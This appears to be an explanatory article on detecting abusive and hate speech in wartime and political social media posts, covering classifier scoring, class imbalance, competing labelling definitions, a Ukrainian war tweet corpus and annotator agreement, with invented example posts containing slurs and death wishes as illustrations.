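# Detecting Abusive and Hostile Language in War-Related and Political Social Media: Class Imbalance, Labelling Choices and What Classifiers Learn

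## What a hostile-language classifier does and how it is scored

Hostile-language classifiers are programs that estimate how likely a piece of text, usually a social media post, is to be abusive. Platforms use the estimates to remove posts, show them to fewer people, or decide which ones moderators review first. Researchers use them to measure how much abuse followed an event such as an election debate or a missile strike, and who was targeted. Some classifiers look for offensive language, which covers profanity, insults, threats and attacks whether or not a group is the target. Others look only for hate speech, meaning attacks on people because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity or religion. Tools such as Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, return a toxicity score, which estimates how rude or hostile a comment is likely to seem. People disagree about what counts as offensive,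 hateful or toxic, but classifiers for all three work in much the same way.

### From a post to a label

The usual tool is an encoder, a fairly small language model that turns text into numbers and does not write anything. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) still describes models of the BERT family as the dominant approach to detecting hate speech.

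The program first cuts the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give BERT's vocabulary as 30,000 tokens, so a common word can stay whole while a rare word or a newly coined insult breaks into several pieces. Each token becomes a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers of computation then change each token's numbers according to the tokens on both sides of it. By the end, "pig" in a post about farming and "pig" in a post about a captured soldier have different numbers. The program also puts a marker in front of every post, and the final 768 numbers for that marker serve as a summary of the whole text.

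None of this has anything to do with hostility yet. BERT's makers pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words of English: they picked out 15% of the tokens, blanked out most of those, and adjusted the model's roughly 100 million parameters until it became good at filling the gaps. What turns the result into a classifier is a small final layer. It multiplies each of the 768 summary numbers by a weight and adds up the products, plus a constant:

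z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

Since z can be any number, a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. The output represents the probability that the post is hostile, and a threshold converts it into a label. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set the threshold at 0.5, the common default. A platform that removes posts automatically might well want a higher threshold.

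The weights come from fine-tuning. People label a set of posts, and a training program runs them through the model in small batches, comparing each score with the label. The penalty for a post is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, so a hostile post with a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11 and one with a score of 0.1 gets 2.30. After each batch, the program shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. It can also adjust the encoder, though Jurafsky and Martin note that small changes there are usually enough. The final layer has only 769 numbers to set, which partly explains why people attempt fine-tuning with a few hundred labelled posts.

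### Scoring 100 posts

For example, a test set might contain 100 posts that were not used in training, of which people have labelled 25 hostile and 75 neutral. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags 40 of the 100 posts as hostile, as follows.

| | Hostile, according to people | Neutral, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

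Accuracy is the share of posts that the classifier got right, here 20 + 55 out of 100, or 75%. A program that flags nothing would also score 75%, because it would be right about all 75 neutral posts and wrong about all 25 hostile ones. Its accuracy rises as hostile posts become rarer. In an example from Google's machine-learning course, a class makes up 1% of the data, and a program that never predicts that class scores 99%.

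The two programs differ in recall and precision. Recall is the share of hostile posts that the classifier flags, here 20 of 25, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hostile, here 20 of 40, or 0.50. The program that flags nothing has a recall of 0, and its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is usually treated as 0.

F1 combines the two figures into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / 1.30 = 0.62

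F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies nearer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does (the ordinary average would be 0.65). A classifier therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging every post.

The 0.62 is the F1 for the hostile class. The F1 for the neutral class is calculated the same way, with "not flagged" counted as a prediction of neutral. The classifier left 60 posts unflagged, and 55 of them were neutral, a precision of 0.92. There were 75 neutral posts in all, so recall is 0.73 and F1 is 0.81. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.72, and weights both classes equally regardless of size. The program that flags nothing scores 0.86 on the neutral class and 0 on the hostile class, for a macro F1 of 0.43, which is the baseline for data with this mix of classes.

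A high overall F1 can hide poor performance on a rare class. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language that was not hate speech, and neither. Their best model, which was much simpler than BERT, had an overall F1 of 0.90. On the hate speech class, which was about 5% of the tweets, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The overall figure mostly reflected performance on the offensive class, which made up three quarters of the tweets.

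All these numbers depend on the threshold. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that the classifier in the example gives out only four different scores. Lowering the threshold step by step then produces this:

| Flag every post scoring at least | Posts flagged | Hostile posts among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
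| 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The third row is the classifier from the first table. Which row is best depends on whether a missed threat or a wrongly removed post does more damage, and no metric can settle that. Average precision puts the choice off by summarising the whole table. In the formula from scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, each row's precision counts in proportion to the recall it adds over the row above:

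AP = 0.40 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.70

When a quarter of posts are hostile, a program that gives every post the same score gets an average precision of 0.25, because that score equals the share of hostile posts. An average precision of 0.70 is therefore a much greater achievement when one post in 100 is hostile than when half are, and average precision cannot be compared directly between datasets with different shares of hostile posts.

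### Imbalance, prevalence and overfitting

Class imbalance, where one label has far more examples than the other, makes both training and scoring harder. Google gives the example of a flower dataset with so few roses that most training batches of 20 contain none, so most updates to the model's weights use no examples of roses.

Prevalence is the share of all posts in a given setting that truly carry the label. A dataset's class ratio can differ greatly from prevalence because researchers seldom collect posts at random. The difference affects precision most. The example classifier catches 80% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 20 of every 75 neutral ones. In a set of 10,000 posts of which 100 are hostile, it would catch 80 hostile posts and wrongly flag 2,640 neutral ones. Recall would still be 0.80, but precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.03. Actual precision would probably be higher, since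 this calculation assumes that ordinary neutral posts are as easy to mistake for hostile ones as those in the test set, and many ordinary posts are about everyday topics such as meals.

A classifier overfits when it learns patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new ones. If all six training posts that mention a certain town happen to be hostile, the classifier learns to treat the town's name as evidence of hostility. The smaller the training set, the more such coincidences it contains. Researchers check for overfitting by testing the classifier on posts they held back from training. This catches only some overfitting, because the held-back posts usually come from the same collection, often from the same few months of the same war, and share many of its coincidences.

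### Prompting a large language model instead

A fine-tuned classifier learns its definition of hostility from the labels. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, note that it may therefore need new labelled posts or further training when a platform's policy or a community's norms change. The alternative is to give a large language model the written definition along with the post and prompt it to classify the post. This method can still produce a score. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, describes how ShieldGemma does this. The model takes a post and a written policy, and its score is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its answer. A threshold of 0.5 again converts the score into a label.

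Researchers disagree about whether prompting works as well as fine-tuning. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites one team whose prompted model comfortably beat BERT, and many others whose prompted models only matched fine-tuned encoders or did worse. In one of the larger comparisons, Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on 36 English datasets and tested it on 17 tasks, mostly scored by macro F1. It averaged 70.3 out of 100. The same model with prompts alone averaged 50.4, and GPT5-mini, a larger commercial model from OpenAI, averaged 55.3. GPT5-mini came within about three points of the fine-tuned model when judging whether a post is offensive (89.7 against 92.8). The big gaps were mostly on finer distinctions, such as the type of sexism in a post.

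That comparison favours fine-tuning in two ways. The prompts contained no definitions or annotation guidelines, which prompting is supposed to use, and GPT5-mini was a small model and about a year old by then. More tellingly, when Edman and colleagues retrained their model without the training posts from the dataset used for testing, its average fell to 56.4, only six points above prompting. Some of that loss comes from categories that were absent from the training data. But much of fine-tuning's advantage seems to come from matching one dataset's patterns and its annotators' habits, which helps only if future posts resemble that dataset.

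When a model is prompted with a written policy, minor changes in the policy's wording or presentation can change the verdict on the same post, as *Case as Judge* (2026) notes. Written policies also often omit difficult cases, such as quoted abuse. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) kept the model and official policy unchanged but added a short list of rules and exceptions, which a second model drew up from 240 to 480 labelled examples. Macro F1 rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points on their three benchmarks, two of social media posts and one of contract terms. A few hundred labelled posts are therefore still useful to a team that does no fine-tuning, and the team needs labelled posts anyway to measure how often the model is right.

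### War, politics and a small Ukrainian corpus

Such labels are scarce for wartime posts. To supply some for Ukrainian, Stetsenko (2023), in *When a Language Question Is at Stake*, collected 2,043 Ukrainian tweets about the Russian invasion, posted between September 2022 and March 2023. The finished corpus labels 500 of them offensive and 1,543 neutral, so a program that flagged nothing would be 75.5% accurate on it. Reading such tweets is distressing, particularly for people whose relatives are living through the war, so she designed the process to have annotators read as few of them as possible. In the first round, 15 volunteers labelled 300 tweets by hand. She then trained several models on those tweets, each ending in a single sigmoid output like the one described above, and used one of the models to label another 700, which three annotators checked. In the third round, a model labelled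 the remaining 1,043, and the same three annotators checked only the tweets that scored between 0.40 and 0.55, where the model was least certain.

Posts like these are harder to classify than insults between strangers in a comment thread, which most onlookers can agree are abusive. In a war, hostility towards the enemy is widespread, and the people around the author accept much of it. If a woman wishes death on the soldiers shelling her town, her post is a threat or an attack by most definitions, but many of her neighbours would not call it abuse. Stetsenko expected Ukrainians in the country and abroad to see the war's atrocities in much the same way, because of family ties and a strong national identity. If so, Ukrainian annotators can agree with one another and still label posts differently from annotators with no side in the war. Election campaigns have a milder version of the problem,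 since contempt for the other party is ordinary campaign talk.

A classifier can also confuse hostility with stance, meaning which side a post supports. A post can defend an invasion politely or oppose it in foul language. But if most of the abuse in a training set comes from one side, words typical of that side will help the model predict the label, and the training procedure does not distinguish them from the abuse itself.

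Stetsenko observed that new reports of crimes each day influenced her volunteers' decisions as they worked, so a label may depend partly on the day someone assigned it. The posts also change over time. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) follows how sentiment, stance and framing in pro-Israel and pro-Palestine channels evolve during military escalation. Vocabulary changes too. One of the hashtags in Stetsenko's search was FreeLeopards, a demand that Germany allow its Leopard tanks to go to Ukraine, which readers would not have understood that way two years earlier.

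## How the definition of offensiveness decides the labels

Annotators label posts according to a written definition, and these definitions vary widely between research teams. Davidson and colleagues sorted tweets into three classes, including hate speech and offensive language. With the same annotations, a researcher who needs only two labels can count 5% of the tweets as hostile by including only hate speech, or 81% by adding the offensive class.

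### The main schemes

The widest scheme in common use comes from Marcos Zampieri and colleagues, who published it in 2019 with a set of labelled English tweets. As Stetsenko summarises their definition, a post is offensive if it contains any foul language or a targeted offence, whether open or implied. This includes insults and threats, but also "it's fucking freezing in here", which attacks nobody. To separate such cases, Zampieri's team added two more layers of labels. The second layer records whether an offensive post has a target, and the third records whether that target is an individual, a group or something else. A classifier trained only on the first layer is given the same label for untargeted swearing and death threats.

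Davidson and colleagues wanted to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult its members. Everything else that was rude went into the offensive class. They had in mind people quoting rap lyrics, teenagers using slurs during video games, and Black Americans using a reclaimed slur among themselves. They also told the coders that no single word, however offensive, made a tweet hateful by itself. The coders still tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as only offensive, although the definition makes no such distinction.

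That definition does not specify which groups count. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) were somewhat more explicit in *HATEDAY*, for which they labelled 240,000 tweets, all posted on 21 September 2022. They also used three classes. A tweet was hateful if it promoted violence against a person or group, or directly attacked, abused or threatened them, because of a characteristic the tweet's author believed they had. They give gender and race as examples of characteristics, but their annotators also recorded hate over politics, age and occupation. Insults, threats and swearing without such a motive were labelled offensive.

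Stetsenko started from a list that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy drew up in 2016 for finding racist and sexist tweets. It has eleven signs, six of which concern a minority: attacking one, silencing one, stereotyping one and so on. She cut the list to four criteria. A tweet is offensive if it

1. promotes xenophobia or uses a sexist or racist slur;
2. implies a direct attack on a person or a group of people;
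3. promotes violence or abuse, openly or covertly;
4. promotes misconceptions or misrepresentations aimed at violence or harm.

Stetsenko's criteria omit the word "minority", which appears in Waseem and Hovy's list. The omission makes sense for a country under invasion, where much of the hostility is aimed at a large foreign army and its president, but it greatly widens the label. An insult to Putin clearly meets Stetsenko's second criterion but falls outside most of Waseem and Hovy's list.

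The third and fourth criteria are harder to apply. In the third, "covertly" presumably covers a post that hints at violence without naming it. But during a war many ordinary posts support some form of violence, and a polite request for donations to buy attack drones promotes it directly. It is unclear from the criteria whether lawful self-defence is an exception. The fourth criterion would cover a false rumour that refugees had poisoned a well, if the author wanted people to attack them, even if the post contained no insult. To apply it, annotators have to decide whether a claim is false, and they may not know this about a recent strike or massacre.

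### Language and sense in the Ukrainian corpus

Stetsenko's volunteers applied these criteria to the first 300 tweets, choosing from four labels that distinguished a tweet's wording from its meaning, or "sense". The examples here are invented because she withheld the text of the tweets.

| | Neutral sense | Offensive sense |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral language | "The bridge is open again." | "That village deserves another night of shelling." |
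| Offensive language | "We survived the fucking winter!" | "Burn in hell, you bastards." |

She adapted the idea from a Dutch corpus with three labels: explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and not offensive. Unlike the Dutch labels, hers include a category for tweets that swear without offending anyone, shown in the bottom left cell. Soldiers and civilians under fire probably write many such tweets.

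She then merged the four labels into two according to sense, so both cells on the right became offensive and both on the left became neutral. This is a sensible choice for moderation, since users don't need protection from someone who swears in relief. However, it does not fit the definition she says she took from Zampieri. Under that definition any foul language makes a post offensive, so three of the four cells would be offensive instead of two. Combining her corpus with one that follows Zampieri exactly will therefore give a classifier contradictory training labels for posts that contain foul language but are neutral in sense.

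The merger also removed the record of each tweet's wording, because the published corpus gives only a tweet's ID and a 1 or a 0. Users cannot pick out the neutral tweets that contain swearing, which would show whether a classifier mistakes swear words for hostility, or the politely worded offensive tweets, which are likely to be the hardest to catch. Stetsenko does not report how many tweets had each combination of labels, so the size of the loss is unknown. Keeping two columns for those 300 tweets would have taken no extra work. The other 1,743 never had separate labels, because the models she used gave a single score for offensiveness. Adding them now would mean asking people to read all those tweets.

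Stetsenko also told annotators to ignore hashtags and emojis, because she thought opinions would have varied even more with them included. She is probably right, given that one of her search terms was the hashtag RussiaIsATerroristState. Waseem and Hovy, by contrast, had counted support for a "problematic" hashtag as a sign of hate. But readers on Twitter saw the whole tweet, including the emojis. Under Stetsenko's rule, a casualty report followed by a laughing face is labelled neutral, even though the emoji turns the news into mockery.

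### Definitions in other conflicts

Hofmann, Sommermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Speech and Sentiment of YouTube Video Comments*, studied German comments on news videos about Israel and Palestine from October and November 2023. Their introduction describes hate speech in the usual way, but for labelling they also included derogatory, sexist, vulgar or profane language, which makes their hate speech label close to Zampieri's offensive label. Three annotators labelled 64.5% of 944 comments as hate speech. A classifier built from this labelled data and additional examples flagged 40.4% of comments on videos from public news services and 31.6% on videos from private ones.

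The 40.4% of comments on the public channels classified as "hate speech" include an unknown number in which people are swearing about the news. Readers who take the term in its ordinary sense will therefore overestimate how many comments attacked people for being Jewish, Arab, Muslim or something similar. The comparison between public and private channels, which reflects rudeness as much as hate, may still hold if the classifier errs equally on both.

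*Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (Ayele, Jalew and colleagues, 2024) separates hateful from offensive tweets in Amharic. The team collected tweets over about 15 months from January 2022, including the last months of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. A tweet was hateful if it promoted prejudice, discrimination, hostility or violence against people because of their group identity. It was offensive if it was likely to cause discomfort or distress without targeting such an identity. Annotators labelled 4,149 of the 8,300 tweets hateful, about half. The team had selected tweets partly by searching for hateful words and choosing tense periods, so the proportion is a poor guide to Amharic Twitter in general.

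Two less visible decisions affected that half. Five people labelled each tweet, and a 2–2 tie went to hate if hate was one of the tied labels. The definition also has no minimum severity. The annotators rated hatefulness from 1 to 5, and among tweets that at least two of them rated as hateful, 72% averaged below 3, a band the paper names "early warning". Only 11% averaged 4 or more, the band for violence and incitement. Some legal definitions of hate speech concentrate on incitement. If the band names are accurate, such a definition would shrink the hateful class to about a ninth of its size.

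### Whether political affiliation counts

In the Amharic data, 53.4% of the target labels were political and 38.8% were ethnic. The two are hard to tell apart because most Ethiopian parties have an ethnic base. All five annotators judged a tweet about "the terrorist Oromo-led government" to be hateful, but they disagreed on whether the target was ethnic, political or both. If the definition had excluded political targets, the tweet's label would have depended on which annotator's answer the researchers used.

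Definitions of hate speech often leave out political groups. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) quotes ten definitions, five from international and civil-society organisations and five from social media platforms. None of the quoted passages names political affiliation, although some are open-ended enough to include it. Reddit's refers to "marginalized or vulnerable groups", which would presumably leave out a governing party or an invading army.

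HateDay's definition of hate includes attacks on political targets. One of its examples of a hateful tweet is "Greens are vermin", about the German party, and political targets account for 66% of the hate in its German sample, the highest share of any language. Two years later, an overlapping team returned to the same day's tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), but counted a tweet as hateful only if it broke the policy Twitter had at the time. The groups they list are defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation, so an attack on a party's voters is at most offensive. Under this definition, they found less hate than in HateDay almost everywhere.

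| Random sample from 21 September 2022 | Hateful in HateDay | Hateful under Twitter's policy |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% |

In German, politics explains most of the difference. Removing the political 66% from HateDay's 1.0% leaves 0.34%, not far above the later study's 0.25%. Each of those figures is based on only about 70 tweets, so much of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

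Leaving out political hate is not enough to explain the lower rate in India. Religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in HateDay's Indian sample, or about 0.70% of all tweets, and Twitter's policy covers religion. The later study found only 0.56% for all kinds of hate combined, so removing political hate would not have lowered the rate enough even if all the non-religious hate in HateDay had been political. Nigeria's rate also fell by almost half, although political hate was less common there to begin with.

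Something else must have changed, most likely who had the final say on each label. In HateDay, a majority of the three annotators decided. In the later study, the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful and corrected the label if it did not match the policy. A strict reviewer may well have rejected many borderline attacks that local annotators had labelled hateful. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it suggests that two teams can differ by a factor of three on the same day's tweets for reasons other than the list of protected groups.

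There are good reasons both to count attacks on political groups as hate speech and to exclude them. Calling a party's supporters vermin is as dehumanising as calling an ethnic group vermin, and a party can be a proxy for an ethnic group, as in Ethiopia. But people choose their politics, parties hold power, and voters need to be able to attack them harshly. Tonneau and colleagues included political targets in HateDay, but they warn that moderators who fail to separate hate from political criticism will face accusations of bias, and that governments can misuse hate speech laws for censorship. The practical solution for a dataset is to label the target separately, as HateDay did, so that users can include political hate or leave it out. The subtraction for German was possible only because of that label.

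Platforms have to decide how to treat the word "Zionist", which is difficult because it names supporters of a political movement but people also use it to mean Jews or Israelis. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to treat it as a substitute for those groups only in narrow circumstances, such as when a post compared Zionists to rats or when context made clear that the author meant Jews. In July 2024 it widened the rule to cover posts that claimed Zionists run the world or control the media, compared them to pigs or filth, called for physical harm to them or denied their existence, unless the post was explicitly about the political movement. Meta still allowed criticism of Zionism as an ideology.

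The change listed kinds of attack that usually show that a political term is being used to refer to an ethnic or religious group. It did not make political affiliation a protected characteristic. This rule is more precise than protecting the word "Zionist" in every case or in none, but it is harder to turn into training labels because annotators have to judge what an author meant by the word. Posts labelled before July 2024 may also be mislabelled under the current rule.

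### Whether soldiers and armies count

Most definitions of hate speech cover attacks on people for who they are, so they don't cover attacks on soldiers for their occupation. Stetsenko's second criterion covers an attack on any group, so wishing death on the Russian army is offensive in her corpus, at least as the criteria are written.

Some labelling schemes also include groups defined by what their members have done. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) describes a dataset of 56,869 tweets linked to news articles. At least two annotators marked 8,715 of them as hateful. The targeted groups include criminals, as well as groups defined by race, appearance, class and politics, and most of the tweets that called for action against someone were about criminals. By the same logic, a wartime dataset could count hatred of soldiers or suspected war criminals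 as hate speech.

People often identify soldiers by nationality as well as by job, though, as in "Russian soldiers". Many Ukrainians call Russian troops "orcs", after the monsters in Tolkien, and some use the word for Russians in general. An annotator who sees "the orcs should all burn" has to guess whether the writer means the troops or Russians in general.

On 10 March 2022, two weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reuters reported on internal emails in which Meta told moderators to allow some calls for violence that its hate speech rules normally prohibited. The exception covered calls for violence against Russian soldiers, except prisoners of war, and against Russians more generally when the post was clearly about the invasion. A spokesperson gave "death to the Russian invaders" as an example and said that Meta still banned credible calls for violence against Russian civilians.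 Reuters listed about a dozen countries where the exception applied, but the next day Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said it applied only in Ukraine. Within days, Meta told moderators never to read the exception as condoning violence against Russians in general. It also prohibited calls to kill heads of state, some of which the first version had allowed.

So for authors in Ukraine, the same words broke the rules at the start of the month and were allowed in the middle of it. Even careful labelling can't make a classifier right on both dates. Each label in such a dataset needs to include the date, the country and the rule the annotator was applying.

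Later that year the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a Latvian user's post that compared the Russian army in Ukraine to the Nazis and ended with lines from a Soviet war poem about killing fascists. Meta had removed the post as hate speech but restored it after the Board took up the case. The Board ruled that the hate speech rule does not protect soldiers from accusations of serious wrongdoing or from provocative historical comparisons. It also found that the poem, in context, described a state of mind and was not a call to kill anyone.

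### Whether quoted abuse counts

The poem also raises the problem that a post can contain somebody else's hostile words. In one HateDay tweet that models wrongly scored as hateful, the writer asked whether it was "the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'". The annotators had labelled the tweet neutral because the writer was only repeating the insult. Under a literal reading of Zampieri's definition, however, a post that quotes a swear word is offensive, because it contains foul language no matter whose it is.

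Human coders can also mislabel tweets that use a slur in order to object to it. Davidson and colleagues found that their coders had marked a tweet as hate speech for asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'", then the name of an American football team. The researchers suspected that the coders had skimmed the tweet and reacted to the slur.

The case for excluding quotations from the hostile label is strong for wartime posts. Witnesses report what soldiers shouted at them, and journalists translate threats from state television. If annotators label those posts hostile, a classifier learns to flag the people documenting abuse. But people can also spread a threat by quoting it. Someone who posts a general's threat and adds "he has a point" is doing this, and so is someone who approves of the threat and posts it without comment.

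Annotators need to know whether a tweet's author endorses the words it quotes, and often the text alone does not tell them. Stetsenko's volunteers could label a tweet as offensive in language but neutral in sense, which suits a quotation that the author condemns. But her instruction to ignore hashtags removed one of the few clues to the author's view. If a tweet consists of a Russian official's threat followed by the hashtag StandWithUkraine, only the hashtag shows that the author opposes the threat.

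### Five posts under four definitions

Five invented posts, written as if by people in Ukraine, illustrate the combined effect of these choices. Each is labelled under Zampieri's definition, Stetsenko's criteria after merging by sense, HateDay's hateful class and Twitter's 2022 policy.

| Post | Zampieri: offensive | Stetsenko: offensive | HateDay: hateful | Twitter's policy: hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
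| "Third night without power. Fuck this war." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Death to the soldiers who shelled our school." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Peace Party voters are vermin." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Russians are subhuman, all of them." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A man on the tram called my gran a Ukrainian bitch. Nobody said a word." | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hostile share | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

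Some of these labels are debatable. The second post singles out soldiers for what they did, so it is marked "no" in the last two columns. If it read "Death to Russian soldiers", an annotator could reasonably label it an attack on a nationality, which would raise the shares in those columns to 60% and 40%. Such posts are rare in ordinary traffic, so the choice hardly matters there, but they could make up a large part of the hostile class in a collection of tweets about an invasion.

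The definition of offensiveness also affects a classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier reproduces Stetsenko's labels perfectly and someone tests it against Twitter's policy. It flags three posts, one of which breaks the policy, so recall is 1.00, precision is 0.33 and F1 is 0.50. When a model does badly on another team's dataset, part of the drop may come from a difference in definitions, and the score does not show how much.

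### Splitting the definition into questions

Stetsenko's grid was in effect a checklist with two questions, one about wording and one about meaning. Girón and colleagues extended the idea to ten. A large language model answers yes or no to each of these about a post:

- Does it target someone for an inherent or protected characteristic?
- Is it derogatory or hostile towards them?
- Does it use a slur?
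- Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
- Does it blame the group for society's problems?
- Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
- Does it threaten or wish harm?
- Does it incite or endorse violence?
- Does the author endorse the message, as opposed to quoting it, reporting it or making fun of it?
- Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

The model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, none of which is whether the post is hate speech. Each question goes in a separate prompt, with a short explanation and a few examples. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no branches, then learns from a labelled dataset which combinations of answers that dataset's annotators treated as hateful. Annotators of one dataset might have treated a slur alone as hateful, while those of another might also have required a protected target. Anyone can see from the branches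 which definition the annotators followed in practice, which may differ from the one in their instructions.

Girón and colleagues tried this with eight language models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained on three datasets and tested on five. Ordinary fine-tuning usually scored higher on the dataset used for training, but the margin narrowed as the models got larger. The checklist generalised better to the other datasets, where it matched or beat fine-tuning in several cases. It requires ten model calls for every post.

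This approach is useful for wartime posts because a platform can change its rule without having the posts annotated again. Annotators would probably say that "Death to the soldiers who shelled our school" doesn't target a protected group but does wish harm. A platform that decided to allow such posts, as Meta did, could change how it treats that combination of answers and leave all ten answers as they are.

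The checklist in its present form would only partly manage this. The first question leaves open who is protected, so the language model must classify soldiers, party voters and "Zionists" with no more guidance than an annotator would have. Because the prompts run separately, the model may also answer one question about Russian soldiers and the next about all Russians. A version for conflicts would need to ask about nationality, political affiliation and military role separately. The last question, about how a reasonable member of the group would feel, is as open to argument as the original label, particularly when the group is an army that is shelling the people answering.

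## How far human annotators agree about wartime posts

People who apply the same definition to the same post often choose different labels. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label, but some of those matches happen by chance. If each annotator labelled a random 60% of posts neutral and the rest abusive without reading any, they would still agree on 52%. Researchers therefore usually report kappa or alpha, which correct for chance.

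### How kappa works

Fleiss' kappa is for posts that several people have labelled. It starts with the share of annotator pairs who agree about each post. If n people label post i, and nᵢⱼ of them choose label j, that share is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

P̄ is the average of these shares over all posts. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which comes from squaring each label's share of all the votes and adding up the squares. Kappa is then

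κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose three people label five posts:

| Post | Offensive votes | Neutral votes | Pairs who agree | Pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

The average, P̄, is 0.73. Six of the 15 votes are offensive and nine are neutral, so Pₑ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.44, which means the annotators got 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

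Cohen's kappa does the same for two annotators, but calculates chance agreement from each person's own mix of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing labels. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are usually close. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022), three annotators judged whether each tweet was pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neither, and alpha and Fleiss' kappa were both 0.49 on one set of tweets. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, but these cut-offs are arbitrary.

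### The first round of the Ukrainian war corpus

Stetsenko recruited 15 volunteers, 7 in Ukraine and 8 abroad, who all labelled the same 300 tweets. Five were professional linguists with some annotation experience, and the others were academics from various fields. After she merged the four labels into two, offensive and neutral, Fleiss' kappa was 0.384.

About 60% of the tweets ended up labelled neutral. If the individual votes split roughly the same way, chance agreement was 52%, as in the example above, and a kappa of 0.384 means two volunteers agreed about 70% of the time. That is low for people who were mostly on the same side of the war and had the same written criteria. Stetsenko recorded where the volunteers lived because she was worried about bias, but she does not report separate kappas for those in Ukraine and abroad.

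For the second round she kept two of the linguists, partly for their training and partly because their Cohen's kappa with each other was 0.625. She settled the final label herself. (An earlier passage in the paper describes the checkers as three linguists from the first round, all living outside Ukraine. If that is right, none of the seven volunteers in Ukraine had a direct say in the other 1,743 labels.)

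The two linguists, whose kappa of 0.625 was the highest of any pair, probably did read the tweets more alike than most pairs, perhaps because of their training. With 300 tweets, a pair's kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.055. If all 105 possible pairs of volunteers had been equally likely to agree, the highest kappa would have reached only about 0.52 by chance.

Two annotators can agree on a tweet's label and both be wrong. Suppose nine of the volunteers count every death wish against Russian soldiers as an attack, and the other six treat it as normal wartime speech. Any two volunteers from the same group will agree about those tweets, so a researcher looking for a pair with a high kappa could get an equally high one with either reading. An adjudicator who steps in only when the two disagree doesn't solve this, because she never sees the tweets they both got wrong.

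Stetsenko seems to have judged correctness by something other than the vote. She writes that 31% of participants "correctly" identified the neutral sense of a tweet she presents as a clear example of a neutral post, but she doesn't explain who decided the correct answer. The 31% may cover only one of the two neutral-sense options. A small set of tweets with agreed answers and written reasons would have been a better basis for choosing annotators than their agreement with each other. It would also have made the later kappa of 0.814, on labels that a model had suggested first, easier to interpret.

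### One rule or many opinions

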